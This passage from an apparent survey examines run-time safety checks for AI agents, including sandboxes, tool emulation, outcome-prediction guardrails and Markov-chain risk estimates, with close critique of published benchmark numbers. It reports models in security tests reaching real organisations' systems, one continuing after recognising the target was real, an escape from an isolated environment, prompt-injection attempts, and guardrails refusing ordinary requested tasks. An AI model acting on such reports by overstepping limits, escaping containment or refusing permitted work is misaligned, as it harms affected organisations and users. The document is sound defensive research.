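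In a separate test of recovery, Cordon undid failed steps in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. Git had ignored files it wasn't tracking, which would usually include a server's old logs.

One of Cordon's test cases resembles the disk-space example. A cleanup command deletes many files in a folder the agent is allowed to change, and Cordon cancels the command because it exceeds the limit on deletions. The same rule would probably stop the agent from deleting a folder of separate logs. If the company had packed the logs into one archive, deleting it would count as a single deletion and pass.

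An outbox works for a message that needs no reply. But an agent that buys a train ticket and needs the booking number for its next step can't continue until the payment goes through. A simulated service could return a made-up number, but that wouldn't show whether the train was full. Payment companies often provide test accounts, which can confirm that a request has the right format but not that the real customer has enough money.

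Once an action has reached an outside system, the agent's system can only compensate for it. In Yan's example, an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the system has to send a second request to shut the server down. This works only if someone has defined a suitable compensating action for each original one. Nothing can compensate for disclosing a secret, which is why YoloFS can ask the user before the agent reads a sensitive file.

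### Changes between the check and the action

The real environment may change after the check copies it and before the action runs. For example, while an administrator considers the log deletion overnight, the storage team might erase the backup that made the deletion safe.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents that read something in one step and rely on it in a later one. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study used a benchmark of 66 tasks and that its combined countermeasures reduced the share of trajectories with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

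Web pages are especially difficult because they can change on their own while the agent's language model is choosing what to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the click may then land on something that wasn't there when the model read the page. A thorough check makes this more likely because it adds to the delay. The paper proposes checking again for relevant changes immediately before the action. This shortens the time in which the page can change unnoticed but can't eliminate it, because a browser can't check the page and click in one indivisible step.

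A database can lock records so that nobody else changes them during a transaction, and some online services accept an edit only if the document still has the version number that the editor last saw. A similar check for the disk-space agent could require that the folder and its backup have not changed since the simulation, but the backup system would have to support it.

### Verifying that the copy is isolated

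All of this assumes that actions in the copy don't affect the real environment. Wu and colleagues state that they trust the container's boundary. If that boundary fails, the trial run takes real effect before anyone has approved the action.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that even specialists can fail to isolate a test environment. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to run in a closed environment operated with an outside partner, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

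Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic started the review only because OpenAI had reported a different failure, in which models broke out of an isolated environment.

The false belief that the environment was isolated also led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, so they don't establish that newer models are safer. A sandbox doesn't provide isolation if it relies on the agent to notice that it can reach real systems.

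Anthropic concludes that someone should have tested every route to the internet before the runs began and monitored the logs during them. Copies used for run-time checks need the same precautions. Before using a copy, a program can try to reach an outside address and a production database from inside it, and stop if either attempt succeeds. The program needs to repeat this test whenever someone changes the configuration, because the change may open a route out of the sandbox.

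### Digital twins and emulated tools

Some environments can't be copied. For physical equipment, engineers use a digital twin, a computer model of one particular system that they keep up to date with measurements from the real one. The operator of a water plant can close a valve in the twin and see what pressure it predicts before touching the real valve. Winfield's robot used a simple version of this when it updated its simulator with the positions of nearby robots.

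A copied server runs the same code as the original, but a digital twin relies on equations and estimates. If a valve has worn down and no sensor measures the wear, the twin will keep predicting how an unworn valve would behave. Operators therefore need to compare the twin's predictions regularly with what the equipment does.

A language model can simulate a software tool, an approach Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 with ToolEmu. The model receives a description of the tool and the agent's request, then writes a response the tool might plausibly return. Another language model rates the completed sequence of actions and responses for risk. Testers can therefore try an agent on a banking tool, for example, without building the tool.

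The original benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be failures in the real world, so nearly a third were false alarms. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automated rating. That figure comes from 2023 models and is weak evidence about current ones.

An emulated tool can also return false information. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, give the example of a user who wants to stop the programs using the most processing power. ToolEmu generates a fictitious list of programs and identification numbers, so the rest of the simulation concerns programs that don't exist. Their evaluator runs the agent's first read-only commands on the real computer and emulates only what follows. For the disk-space agent, this would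 supply the real file names and sizes before the emulator simulated the deletion.

Lin and Milani Fard tested whether a written description of the possible risks improves a model's safety ratings. On 162 recorded cases, accuracy rose from 54.9% without a description to 73.5% with one written by GPT-4. They didn't test whether the real information helps. They also assume that reading data is harmless, which they acknowledge is false when the data includes passwords.

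Wu and colleagues compared predicted effects with observed ones. In one version of Caper, a language model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted the effects. Harm on YoloFS-Ext was 3.9% with this version and 7.8% with the version that ran the command. But the predicting version blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% for the version that ran the command. It blocked every safe twin whose code was in a compiled program, which the model could not read.

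## Asking a language model to predict the outcome

When no copy of the environment is available, as with a live shopping site or someone's phone, a check can use a language model to predict what the action will do. SafePred, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2026, does this for agents that operate a desktop computer or a web browser.

### From a proposed action to a score

Before the agent starts, a language model turns the organisation's safety documents into a list of policies and merges any duplicates. SafePred adds one general policy, that every action must contribute to the task. It then handles each proposed action as follows:

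1. It gathers the inputs: a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.
2. A language model predicts the short-term effect, meaning what will change on the screen. It might predict that a window will close or that an error message will appear.
3. The model predicts the long-term effect on the task. It doesn't list future screens. It states whether the action will bring the task closer to completion, create an obstacle, cause an irreversible change or lead the agent away from its goal.
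4. The model lists the policies that the action would violate and explains each violation.
5. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score, which here represents severity.
6. If the score is no higher than the threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the model explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent receives this feedback in its prompt, revises its plan and proposes another action.

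The agent gets a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues don't specify what happens when it uses them all, but for an irreversible action the safe choice would be to stop and ask a person.

In one SafePred example, an agent has written a script that needs administrator rights. SafePred predicts that the agent will type "password" at the password prompt, which would probably fail and might leave a credential in a log. The action's risk score is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. After receiving feedback, the agent stops at the prompt and waits for the user to type the real password.

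The paper doesn't give the formula for the score. In all four of its worked examples, the rejected action scores 0.8 and the replacement scores 0.0. One rejected action would have obeyed a planted instruction to email an outsider. Another would only have clicked a bookmark button that the agent had already tried several times without success. The score therefore seems to record little more than whether the action violates some policy, and a lack of progress scores as high as a leak. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.8 would have produced the same decisions in these examples.

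### Why SafePred doesn't simulate many steps

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not simulating a long sequence of screens. World models usually learn to predict only the next state. To predict further ahead, the model has to use its own predicted screen as the input for the next prediction, so its errors accumulate.

The other reason is that the danger may not exist when the simulation starts. If an email containing an attacker's instructions arrives while the agent is on its sixth step, a simulation that started at the first step could not have included it.

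SafePred instead asks for the long-term effect directly, based on the current screen. This avoids feeding predicted screens back into the model, but the model still has to work out what will matter later. It also produces no intermediate predictions that someone could compare with what really happened. (How reliable long-range predictions are is a question for the section on testing.)

### The disk-space agent

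Suppose the disk-space agent proposes deleting the log folder, and the policies include "keep the server auditable". The model might predict that the deletion will free 40 gigabytes in the short term, and that in the long term the task will be complete but nobody will be able to restore the records. The model lists the audit policy as violated, the score exceeds the threshold, and the agent receives advice to move the logs to another disk.

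Without the audit policy, SafePred could easily approve the deletion. Its long-term prediction is mainly about progress on the task, and deleting the logs completes the task. The prompt includes an instruction to look for irreversible changes, such as file deletion, but the score depends on policy violations. The general policy wouldn't help, because the deletion contributes to the goal.

Missing facts could cause the same mistake. The model receives only the last seven steps, so if the agent read a note about the auditors ten steps ago, the model won't receive it unless the agent included it in the plan.

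Unclear policies can also produce false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes treated suspicious text on the screen as a risk even when it was harmless. They conclude that a guardrail can predict an action's outcome correctly and still misjudge the risk if its policies are vague.

### Results with a GPT-4o agent

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions or the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes. WASP contains web tasks with planted instructions. The table shows how often the agent complied with the policies and how often it completed the task. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback.

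| Guardrail | Compliance, OS-Harm | Compliance, WASP | Task success, OS-Harm | Task success, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 54.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 77.4% | 16.0% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0% | 89.3% | 17.0% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 92.9% | 24.0% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 97.6% | 35.0% | 97.6% |

A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks. It also judged task success on OS-Harm, while fixed rules determined task success on WASP. Chen and colleagues do not report comparing the language model's judgments with human ones.

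SafePred's policies also came from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so its rules were written for the kinds of risk it was tested on. A company's own policy documents may not include rules written for the risks its agent will face.

On OS-Harm, the safety prompt alone raised compliance to 95%, and SafePred improved on that by four percentage points. The two differed more in task success. The prompt made the agent more cautious and less useful, while SafePred helped it complete more tasks than it did without a guardrail.

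SafePred's task success on WASP was 21 points higher than HarmonyGuard's, and better detection of risky actions probably explains only part of this gap. In a separate test, several guardrails labelled individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard and 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that classifies text according to a written policy. The three wrongly flagged 4.5%, 5.2% and 2.5% of safe actions, respectively. These differences are small, so the advice and revised plans may matter more than the safe or unsafe labels.

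The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. Chen and colleagues tested six language models as the predictor on OS-Harm. With the best two, compliance was 98% to 99% and task success was 35% to 38%. With the other four, compliance was 92% to 94% and task success was 19% to 24%, about the same success as with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for a serious risk.

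One of those four is SafePred-8B, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on about 1,600 examples of predictions by larger models. It reached 94% compliance and 23% task success. However, the larger models made those predictions on OS-Harm, the same benchmark used to test SafePred-8B, so even this result may be too favourable.

### The evidence on delayed harm

To test whether prediction catches delayed harm, Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks that they considered long-term risks. These are 22 tasks and a variant of each, so they provide less independent evidence than 44 unrelated tasks would. Some, such as a task about sending API keys (passwords that programs use), seem to involve immediate harm.

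The agent complied on 41 of these 44 tasks (93.2%) without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. If three outcomes had changed at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three favouring SafePred. The agent also complied on all 44 with the general safety prompt, but it then completed only one of the tasks.

The paper reports 35.0% task success for SafePred on this long-term subset, which appears to be wrong. That figure is identical to SafePred's success rate on all of OS-Harm, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 equals 35.0%. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of completed tasks. The other 56 tasks make up the short-term group, so SafePred's long-term figure is its total minus its completed short-term tasks.

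| Guardrail | Short-term tasks completed (of 56) | Long-term tasks completed (of 44) | All tasks completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| General safety prompt | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Policies in the prompt | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| HarmonyGuard | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| SafePred | 24 | 11 (calculated) | 35 |

The published figures add up correctly for every guardrail except SafePred. Calculated the same way as the others, SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks was 11 of 44, or 25%. The agent completed ten of these tasks without a guardrail, one fewer than with SafePred.

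The same error affects a test in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of SafePred. Without the long-term prediction, the agent completed 22.7% of the long-term tasks. This is only one task fewer than the corrected figure, though it looks like a large loss compared with the uncorrected 35.0%. Compliance fell to about 93%, the same level as without any guardrail. The direct evidence that long-term prediction helps is therefore a difference of about three tasks in compliance and one in success.

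Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks focus on immediate violations and rarely represent delayed or cumulative harm. They also tested a system they had built themselves. The section on testing describes a rerun by other researchers.

### What later designs changed

Three later systems keep the basic idea but differ in what they predict and how they use the prediction.

| System | What it predicts | What it does about a risk |
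|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and the effect on the task | Gives the agent feedback and asks for another action |
| SeerGuard | The next phone screen | Refuses to continue the task |
| Vanguard, trained with JANUS | What the agent will do in the rest of the run | Blocks the action |
| SafeMCP | The next state and the tools that would be dangerous there | Blocks the action or withholds those tools at the next step |

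### Training one model to predict and to judge

SafePred can use a language model with no special training in predicting screens or judging risks. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model to do both for agents that operate a phone. It first rejects openly malicious instructions from the user. It then checks each action, using a screenshot to write a short description of the next screen, label the action safe or unsafe and give a reason. SeerGuard uses a text description instead of a generated image because safety usually depends on what has changed, not on the screen's exact appearance. It has no numerical score or threshold, and a single "unsafe" label ends the task.

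Recordings of harmful phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues combined four kinds of training data, for a total of 148,000 examples. Of these, 59,000 were text about general safety, 33,000 showed phone actions with their results and safety labels, 48,000 were yes-or-no questions about the next screen, and 8,000 were invented text descriptions of phone actions.

The SeerGuard tests support the claim that predicting a state is different from predicting a risk. Other researchers had built MobileWorld from the same base model as SeerGuard's, but trained it only to predict phone screens. MobileWorld answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the base model and 83.2% for people. But it caught only 51% of unsafe trajectories in the MobileRisk benchmark, while the base model caught 64%. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and caught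 79% of the unsafe trajectories.

MobileRisk contains 102 unsafe and 102 safe trajectories. SeerGuard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 40%.

Yu and colleagues tested the complete system on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their main results are weighted averages of several rates. The same averages at different weights make it possible to calculate the underlying rates, shown here without and with SeerGuard:

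| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the high-risk completions, but the two stronger agents also completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks, a considerable drawback for ordinary users. The weighted averages partly obscure this drawback because most of the published settings give more weight to high-risk tasks.

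The special training seems to have reduced false alarms more than it improved detection. When Yu and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-VL as the guard for the Qwen3-VL agent, the agent completed 14% of the high-risk tasks, almost the same as with SeerGuard. The untrained guard refused 29% of the low-risk tasks, however, compared with SeerGuard's 17%. (These rates also come from the weighted averages.)

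Some of the remaining refusals may come from the safety labels in the training data. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt and the agent clicks the checkout button. The description correctly predicts that the payment page will open, but the action is labelled "unsafe" as an unauthorised purchase, even though the user asked for it and the button only opens the next page, as in the WebGuard study's false alarms. SeerGuard's model could predict the next screen correctly and still refuse a reasonable action.

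### Rewarding forecasts that improve the verdict

An accurate forecast can also leave out the detail that matters for safety. For example, a model might correctly predict that a command will delete the logs but not mention that no other copy exists.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that addresses this problem. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Vanguard, first writes a few sentences forecasting what the agent will do next and what will result. It then reads the forecast together with the run so far and chooses one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

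The training data came from simulated runs, which Xiong and colleagues cut off at important decisions. They knew how each run continued, so they could compare a forecast with what actually happened. For each partial run, the model writes eight forecasts and makes eight verdicts from each forecast. The reward for a forecast is:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

*Similarity* measures how well the forecast matches the real continuation. *Usefulness* is the average reward of the eight verdicts that rely on the forecast, and most of a verdict's reward comes from choosing the right label. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and Xiong and colleagues used 0.5.

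In a hypothetical example, two forecasts about the log folder each have a similarity of 0.7, but only one mentions that no copy will remain. If the verdicts score 0.9 on average with that detail and 0.3 without it, the forecasts receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. Training then encourages the model to include that detail.

Xiong and colleagues tested Vanguard on three benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. AgentDojo contains attacks through planted instructions, AgentLAB contains attacks that develop over many steps, and LPS-Bench tests whether agents notice risks in long computer tasks. The table gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed and, for each benchmark, the share of risky tasks that ended in a successful attack or other unsafe result.

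| Guardrail | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | Unsafe results, AgentDojo | Unsafe results, AgentLAB | Unsafe results, LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 58.8% | 6.6% | 12.3% | 32.3% |
| Vanguard trained without forecasts | 52.6% | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Vanguard | 68.0% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Vanguard given the true future | 68.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

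On a fourth benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe results fell from 29.3% without a guardrail to 6.8% with Vanguard.

The comparison with the version trained without forecasts suggests that forecasting helps, particularly on LPS-Bench. But that version did worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo and AgentLAB, so it may be an unusually weak baseline. Giving Vanguard the true future improved its results only slightly, which suggests that forecasting errors caused only a small part of the remaining failures.

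Rewarding forecasts only for similarity doubled the average rate of unsafe results on these three benchmarks, from 7.2% to 14.5%, and cut the completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks to 35.1%. Rewarding them only for usefulness also produced worse results, with an unsafe rate of 12.9% and 39.2% of the harmless tasks completed. If these differences recur in repeated runs, a forecast needs to be both accurate and relevant to the verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained and evaluated each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

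The researchers measured the completion of harmless tasks only on AgentDojo, which has 97 of them. The largest safety gain was on LPS-Bench, and the study doesn't show how many harmless tasks Vanguard would interrupt there. This matters because a guard can reduce unsafe results simply by blocking more actions. With λ at 0.75, the average rate of unsafe results fell to 3.4%, lower than when Vanguard was given the true future, but the agent completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks.

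Vanguard was much less effective early in a run. When it was given only the first quarter of each trajectory, 49.8% of LPS-Bench tasks had unsafe results, compared with 7.5% when it was given the whole trajectory. A warning that depends on later evidence comes too late to prevent an irreversible action early in the run.

Vanguard's three labels can also let honest mistakes through, because it blocks only actions that it labels unsafe. In its training data, "potentially unsafe" covers cases with a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. If an agent tried to delete the logs because an administrator asked for space, the deletion could easily receive that label and go ahead.

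### Withholding dangerous tools

All of these checks act only after the agent proposes a harmful action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the opportunity beforehand. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software and data. SafeMCP runs on the server that supplies the tools, so it can change the list of tools the agent receives.

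When the agent requests an action, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and classifies it as unsafe, critical or safe. An unsafe state is a catastrophic failure or one that makes failure inevitable. A critical state is acceptable in itself, but at least one available action could lead to a failure. In a safe state, no available action could lead to a failure.

If SafeMCP predicts an unsafe state, it blocks the action and returns an error. Otherwise the action runs, and SafeMCP withholds any tools it predicts would be dangerous at the next step. In one example, an agent with an administrator account might switch off the firewall to keep its connection open. If SafeMCP withholds the tool for doing that, the agent opens only the port it needs.

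SafeMCP might let the disk-space agent find the log folder, then withhold the delete tool while leaving the tools for compressing or moving files. This requires a separate tool for each operation. If the agent does everything through one tool that runs shell commands, withholding that tool would also block the safe options.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. The first trained it to predict the next state and to identify unsafe steps later in a run. The second trained it to write its reasoning in a fixed format. The third used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for classifying states correctly and choosing the right tools to withhold, and penalized it for leaving a dangerous tool available or withholding a safe one.

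Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on their own benchmark of 112 tasks that tempt an agent to acquire more access than it needs. SafeMCP raised the safety rate of a GPT-4o-mini agent from 37% to 92%. Task success also rose, from 17% to 35%, presumably because the agent used a safe method once the dangerous one was unavailable.

On ToolEmu, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o-mini's safety rate from 42% to 98%, while task success changed little, from 17% to 15%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable agent, safety rose from 63% to 94%, but task success fell from 54% to 42%.

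AgentHarm contains both harmful requests and similar harmless ones. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP reduced the average completion score on harmful requests from 0.51 to 0.17, while the score on harmless requests fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. Llama Guard 3, a text filter, prevented more harm, reducing the harmful score to 0.02, but it also reduced the harmless score to 0.60.

Wang and colleagues also tested Safiron, the guardrail that Huang and colleagues designed for complete plans. It raised the GPT-4o agent's safety rate on ToolEmu only from 42% to 45%. The gain may be small partly because Wang and colleagues applied Safiron to one step at a time.

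Training in prediction appears to contribute to SafeMCP's results. Without the first training stage, the ToolEmu safety rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 98% to 80%, and task success fell from 15% to 12%. That stage taught the model both to predict states and to identify unsafe steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

SafeMCP's training environments used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, although the test tasks were different. It was not trained in Agent-SafetyBench's environments, and there it raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 31.2% to 77.6%, compared with the 99% that GPT-4o reached with SafeMCP on ToolEmu. Unfamiliar tools may explain part of this gap, but the tasks also differ.

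GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 144 ToolEmu cases. The verdicts on safety matched in 97.9% of cases. Most cases were presumably safe, so some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues also describe a failed prediction. An agent searched for a guest, and SafeMCP failed to detect that the result was ambiguous, so it left the email tool available. When the agent then tried to send a sensitive access history to the wrong person, SafeMCP detected the danger in that request and blocked the email. This second check relies on the same model, so it works as a backup only if the danger is easier to detect by the time the agent acts.

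## Calculating the chance of later harm from past runs

A language model can forecast the outcome of even an unfamiliar action, but the forecast is a guess. An organisation that has recorded many runs of the same kind of task can instead count how often similar runs ended in harm. No two runs are exactly alike, so a developer first has to group the situations that arise in them into a small number of states.

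### A worked example

Suppose a robot cooks on a stove, and a developer sorts every step of its recorded runs into four states: stove on and attended, stove on and unattended, task finished, or fire. The developer then counts which state followed each step. If 200 of 1,000 attended steps were followed by an unattended one, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.2. The table shows invented estimates.

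| Current state | Next: attended | Next: unattended | Next: finished | Next: fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unattended | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

A run ends when it reaches "finished" or "fire".

This kind of model is called a discrete-time Markov chain. "Discrete-time" means it moves in steps, and "Markov" means the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. In this model, a stove left unattended for twenty steps is no more likely to catch fire at the next step than one somebody has just left.

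A fire can't directly follow an attended step, but it can happen later in the run. The run might also switch between attended and unattended many times first, so there are infinitely many routes to a fire. Two equations cover all of them. Let *a* be the chance of an eventual fire from "attended" and *u* the chance from "unattended". Each is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

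*a* = 0.3*a* + 0.2*u* + 0.5 × 0

*u* = 0.6*a* + 0.3*u* + 0.1 × 1

The first equation simplifies to 0.7*a* = 0.2*u*, so *a* = 2*u*/7. Substituting this into the second equation and multiplying by 7 gives 4.9*u* = 1.2*u* + 0.7, so *u* = 7/37 (18.9%) and *a* = 2/37 (5.4%).

Suppose a rule requires at least a 90% chance that the run never reaches a fire. The chance is 94.6% from "attended" and 81.1% from "unattended", so the check intervenes only in "unattended". A check that calculated the risk for only one step would never intervene, because the chance of avoiding a fire in the next step from "unattended" is exactly 90%.

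Larger chains work the same way, with one equation for each state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) classifies this as probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state. Engineers proposed doing it at run time well before language-model agents existed. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a control system that builds its model in advance. During operation, the system sets the model to the current state and uses it to answer predefined questions or choose the plan most likely to succeed.

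### How ProbGuard builds and uses a chain

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, applied this calculation to agents that run on language models. They later renamed their system ProbGuard.

A developer first describes each situation with predicates, statements that are either true or false. In one example, an agent might heat a metal fork in a microwave. The predicates are "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on", and the state in which both are true is unsafe. Two predicates give four states, and *k* predicates give up to 2^*k*, so the list has to stay short. Wang and Sun use only predicates taken from the safety rule.

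The developer also specifies which states and transitions are possible. For example, a broken plate can't become whole again.

ProbGuard then counts the transitions in the recorded runs. Using these counts directly would give any transition missing from the recordings a probability of zero, so a robot that had not yet started a fire would appear to have no chance of starting one. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition, a technique called Laplace smoothing. Suppose the stove recordings include 16 unattended steps, of which 11 led to "attended", five to "unattended" and none to "fire". Adding 1 to each count gives 12, 6 and 1 out of 19, so the estimated chance of a fire at the next step is 5.3%. Adding 0.1 instead would give 0.6%, because the constant strongly affects the estimate when there is so little data.

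Next, the user states a safety property, such as "the chance of ever reaching the unsafe microwave state must not exceed 5%". At each step of a new run, ProbGuard checks which predicates are true, finds the matching state and compares its risk with the limit. At the start of the microwave task the risk is 4%, so the agent continues. Once the fork is inside, the risk rises to 34% and ProbGuard intervenes before the agent turns the microwave on. It can ask the user, prompt the agent's language model to reconsider, or take a fixed action such as stopping the agent.

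Solving the chain takes about 430 milliseconds, but the answer for each state changes only when somebody rebuilds the chain. ProbGuard therefore calculates the answers in advance and looks them up, which reduces the delay to 5 to 29 milliseconds.

In the 2025 design, ProbGuard scores the state the agent has reached, not the action it proposes next. The 34% is an average over everything the agent did from that state in the recorded runs, including taking the fork out again. For the disk-space agent, ProbGuard would therefore have to intervene before the agent deletes the log folder, perhaps in a state where the agent has found the folder and no other copy of the logs exists. It would need recordings of what agents usually do at that point, and a predicate for whether another copy exists.

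### What the sample-size guarantee covers

ProbGuard's estimates depend on how many runs it learned from. Wang and Sun rely on a theorem by Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. The user chooses an acceptable error ε and a small probability δ. If the recordings contain enough transitions out of every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the calculated risk is within ε of the true risk. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

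Wang and Sun (2025) give an example with ten states, an error of five percentage points and a δ of 1%. One state has 400 recorded transitions, and its most common next state accounts for 20% of them. The formula requires about 1,087 transitions, so the developer has to collect more runs.

That formula limits the error in each transition probability, but a small error there can cause a large error in the final risk. Bazille and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain that usually stays in the same state. Suppose that at each step a system has a 0.1% chance of failing and a 0.1% chance of finishing, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually failing is 50%. If a developer estimates the two probabilities as 0.01% and 0.19%, each estimate is off by only 0.09 percentage points, but the calculated chance of failure is 5%.

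The full theorem therefore requires more data when a chain's outcome can stay undecided for a long time. For the stove, with the same ε and δ, estimating the transition probabilities accurately takes about 1,200 transitions out of each of the two states where the stove is on. An unattended step has only a 10% chance of ending the run, so the theorem requires 121 times as many, or about 144,000 from each state. The resulting guarantee covers a large class of questions about the chain simultaneously.

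A narrower guarantee needs far fewer runs. About 340 complete runs would be enough to estimate only how often a run that starts attended ends in a fire. But a run-time check also needs the risk from later states, which this guarantee doesn't cover. An error of five percentage points is also very large when the true risk is 5.4%.

Even with enough data, the full guarantee depends on assumptions that the developer can't verify from the recordings. Bazille and colleagues assume that the real system is a Markov chain with known states, and that the developer knows which transitions are possible. If the developer wrongly declares a dangerous transition impossible, smoothing won't correct the mistake. The sample also has to be representative of the runs the check will later handle.

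The guarantee covers the calculated probability, but not the decision based on it. If the limit is 10% and the true risk is 12%, an estimate of 8% is within five points of the true risk but still lets the agent continue.

ProbGuard's experiments used 30 recorded runs for each household task or driving scenario, fewer than the theorem requires. Thirty runs of the stove example would contain about 16 unattended steps on average, with nearly a one-in-five chance that no run ended in a fire. Under the theorem, ProbGuard could become reliable with more data, but evidence that the tested version is reliable has to come from its experimental results.

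### ProbGuard's results in homes and traffic

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks that could become dangerous. They compared it with no guardrail and with AgentSpec, the same group's earlier system, which enforces hand-written rules. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state exceeds the risk limit shown in the table. Some runs may count in both columns, because an agent can finish its task and still do something unsafe.

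| Guardrail | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, reconsider, 10% limit | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| ProbGuard, stop, 10% limit | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, stop, 50% limit | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, stop, 70% limit | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% compared with no guardrail, and the agent kept 80.4% of its baseline task completion. Stopping the agent at the same limit reduced unsafe runs by 93.60%, but the agent kept only about 17.5% of its baseline completion.

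AgentSpec is a stronger baseline. It roughly halved the unsafe runs without reducing task completion, and it beat ProbGuard on both measures when ProbGuard stopped at a limit of 50% or 70%. ProbGuard's "reconsider" version had a lower rate of unsafe runs than AgentSpec, but only by about six percentage points. Wang and Sun don't say how many household test runs they did. The published percentages are consistent with about 200 runs per guardrail, and with that many, a six-point gap could be due to chance.

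ProbGuard needs less rule-writing than AgentSpec because Wang and Sun could generate its safety properties automatically from the unsafe conditions listed in the benchmark. People have to write AgentSpec's rules by hand, sometimes with help from a language model.

For driving, Wang and Sun used a simulated car and scenarios that another program had found to cause collisions or break traffic laws. The 2025 version covered seven scenarios and reported warnings between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead, but gave no rate of false alarms. The revised version reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but only at the most lenient threshold, where the shortest warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, too late for any car to brake. Stricter thresholds can give earlier warnings, but their false-alarm rates of 75% and 100% would make those warnings of little practical use.

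Neither test involved an agent working with files, email or a company server. Wang and Sun left these agents out of the 2025 evaluation because benchmarks for such agents have fixed goals and little randomness, which Wang and Sun thought would make violations easier to predict. This may be true of the benchmarks, but real servers vary much more.

### SafetyDrift's states and data

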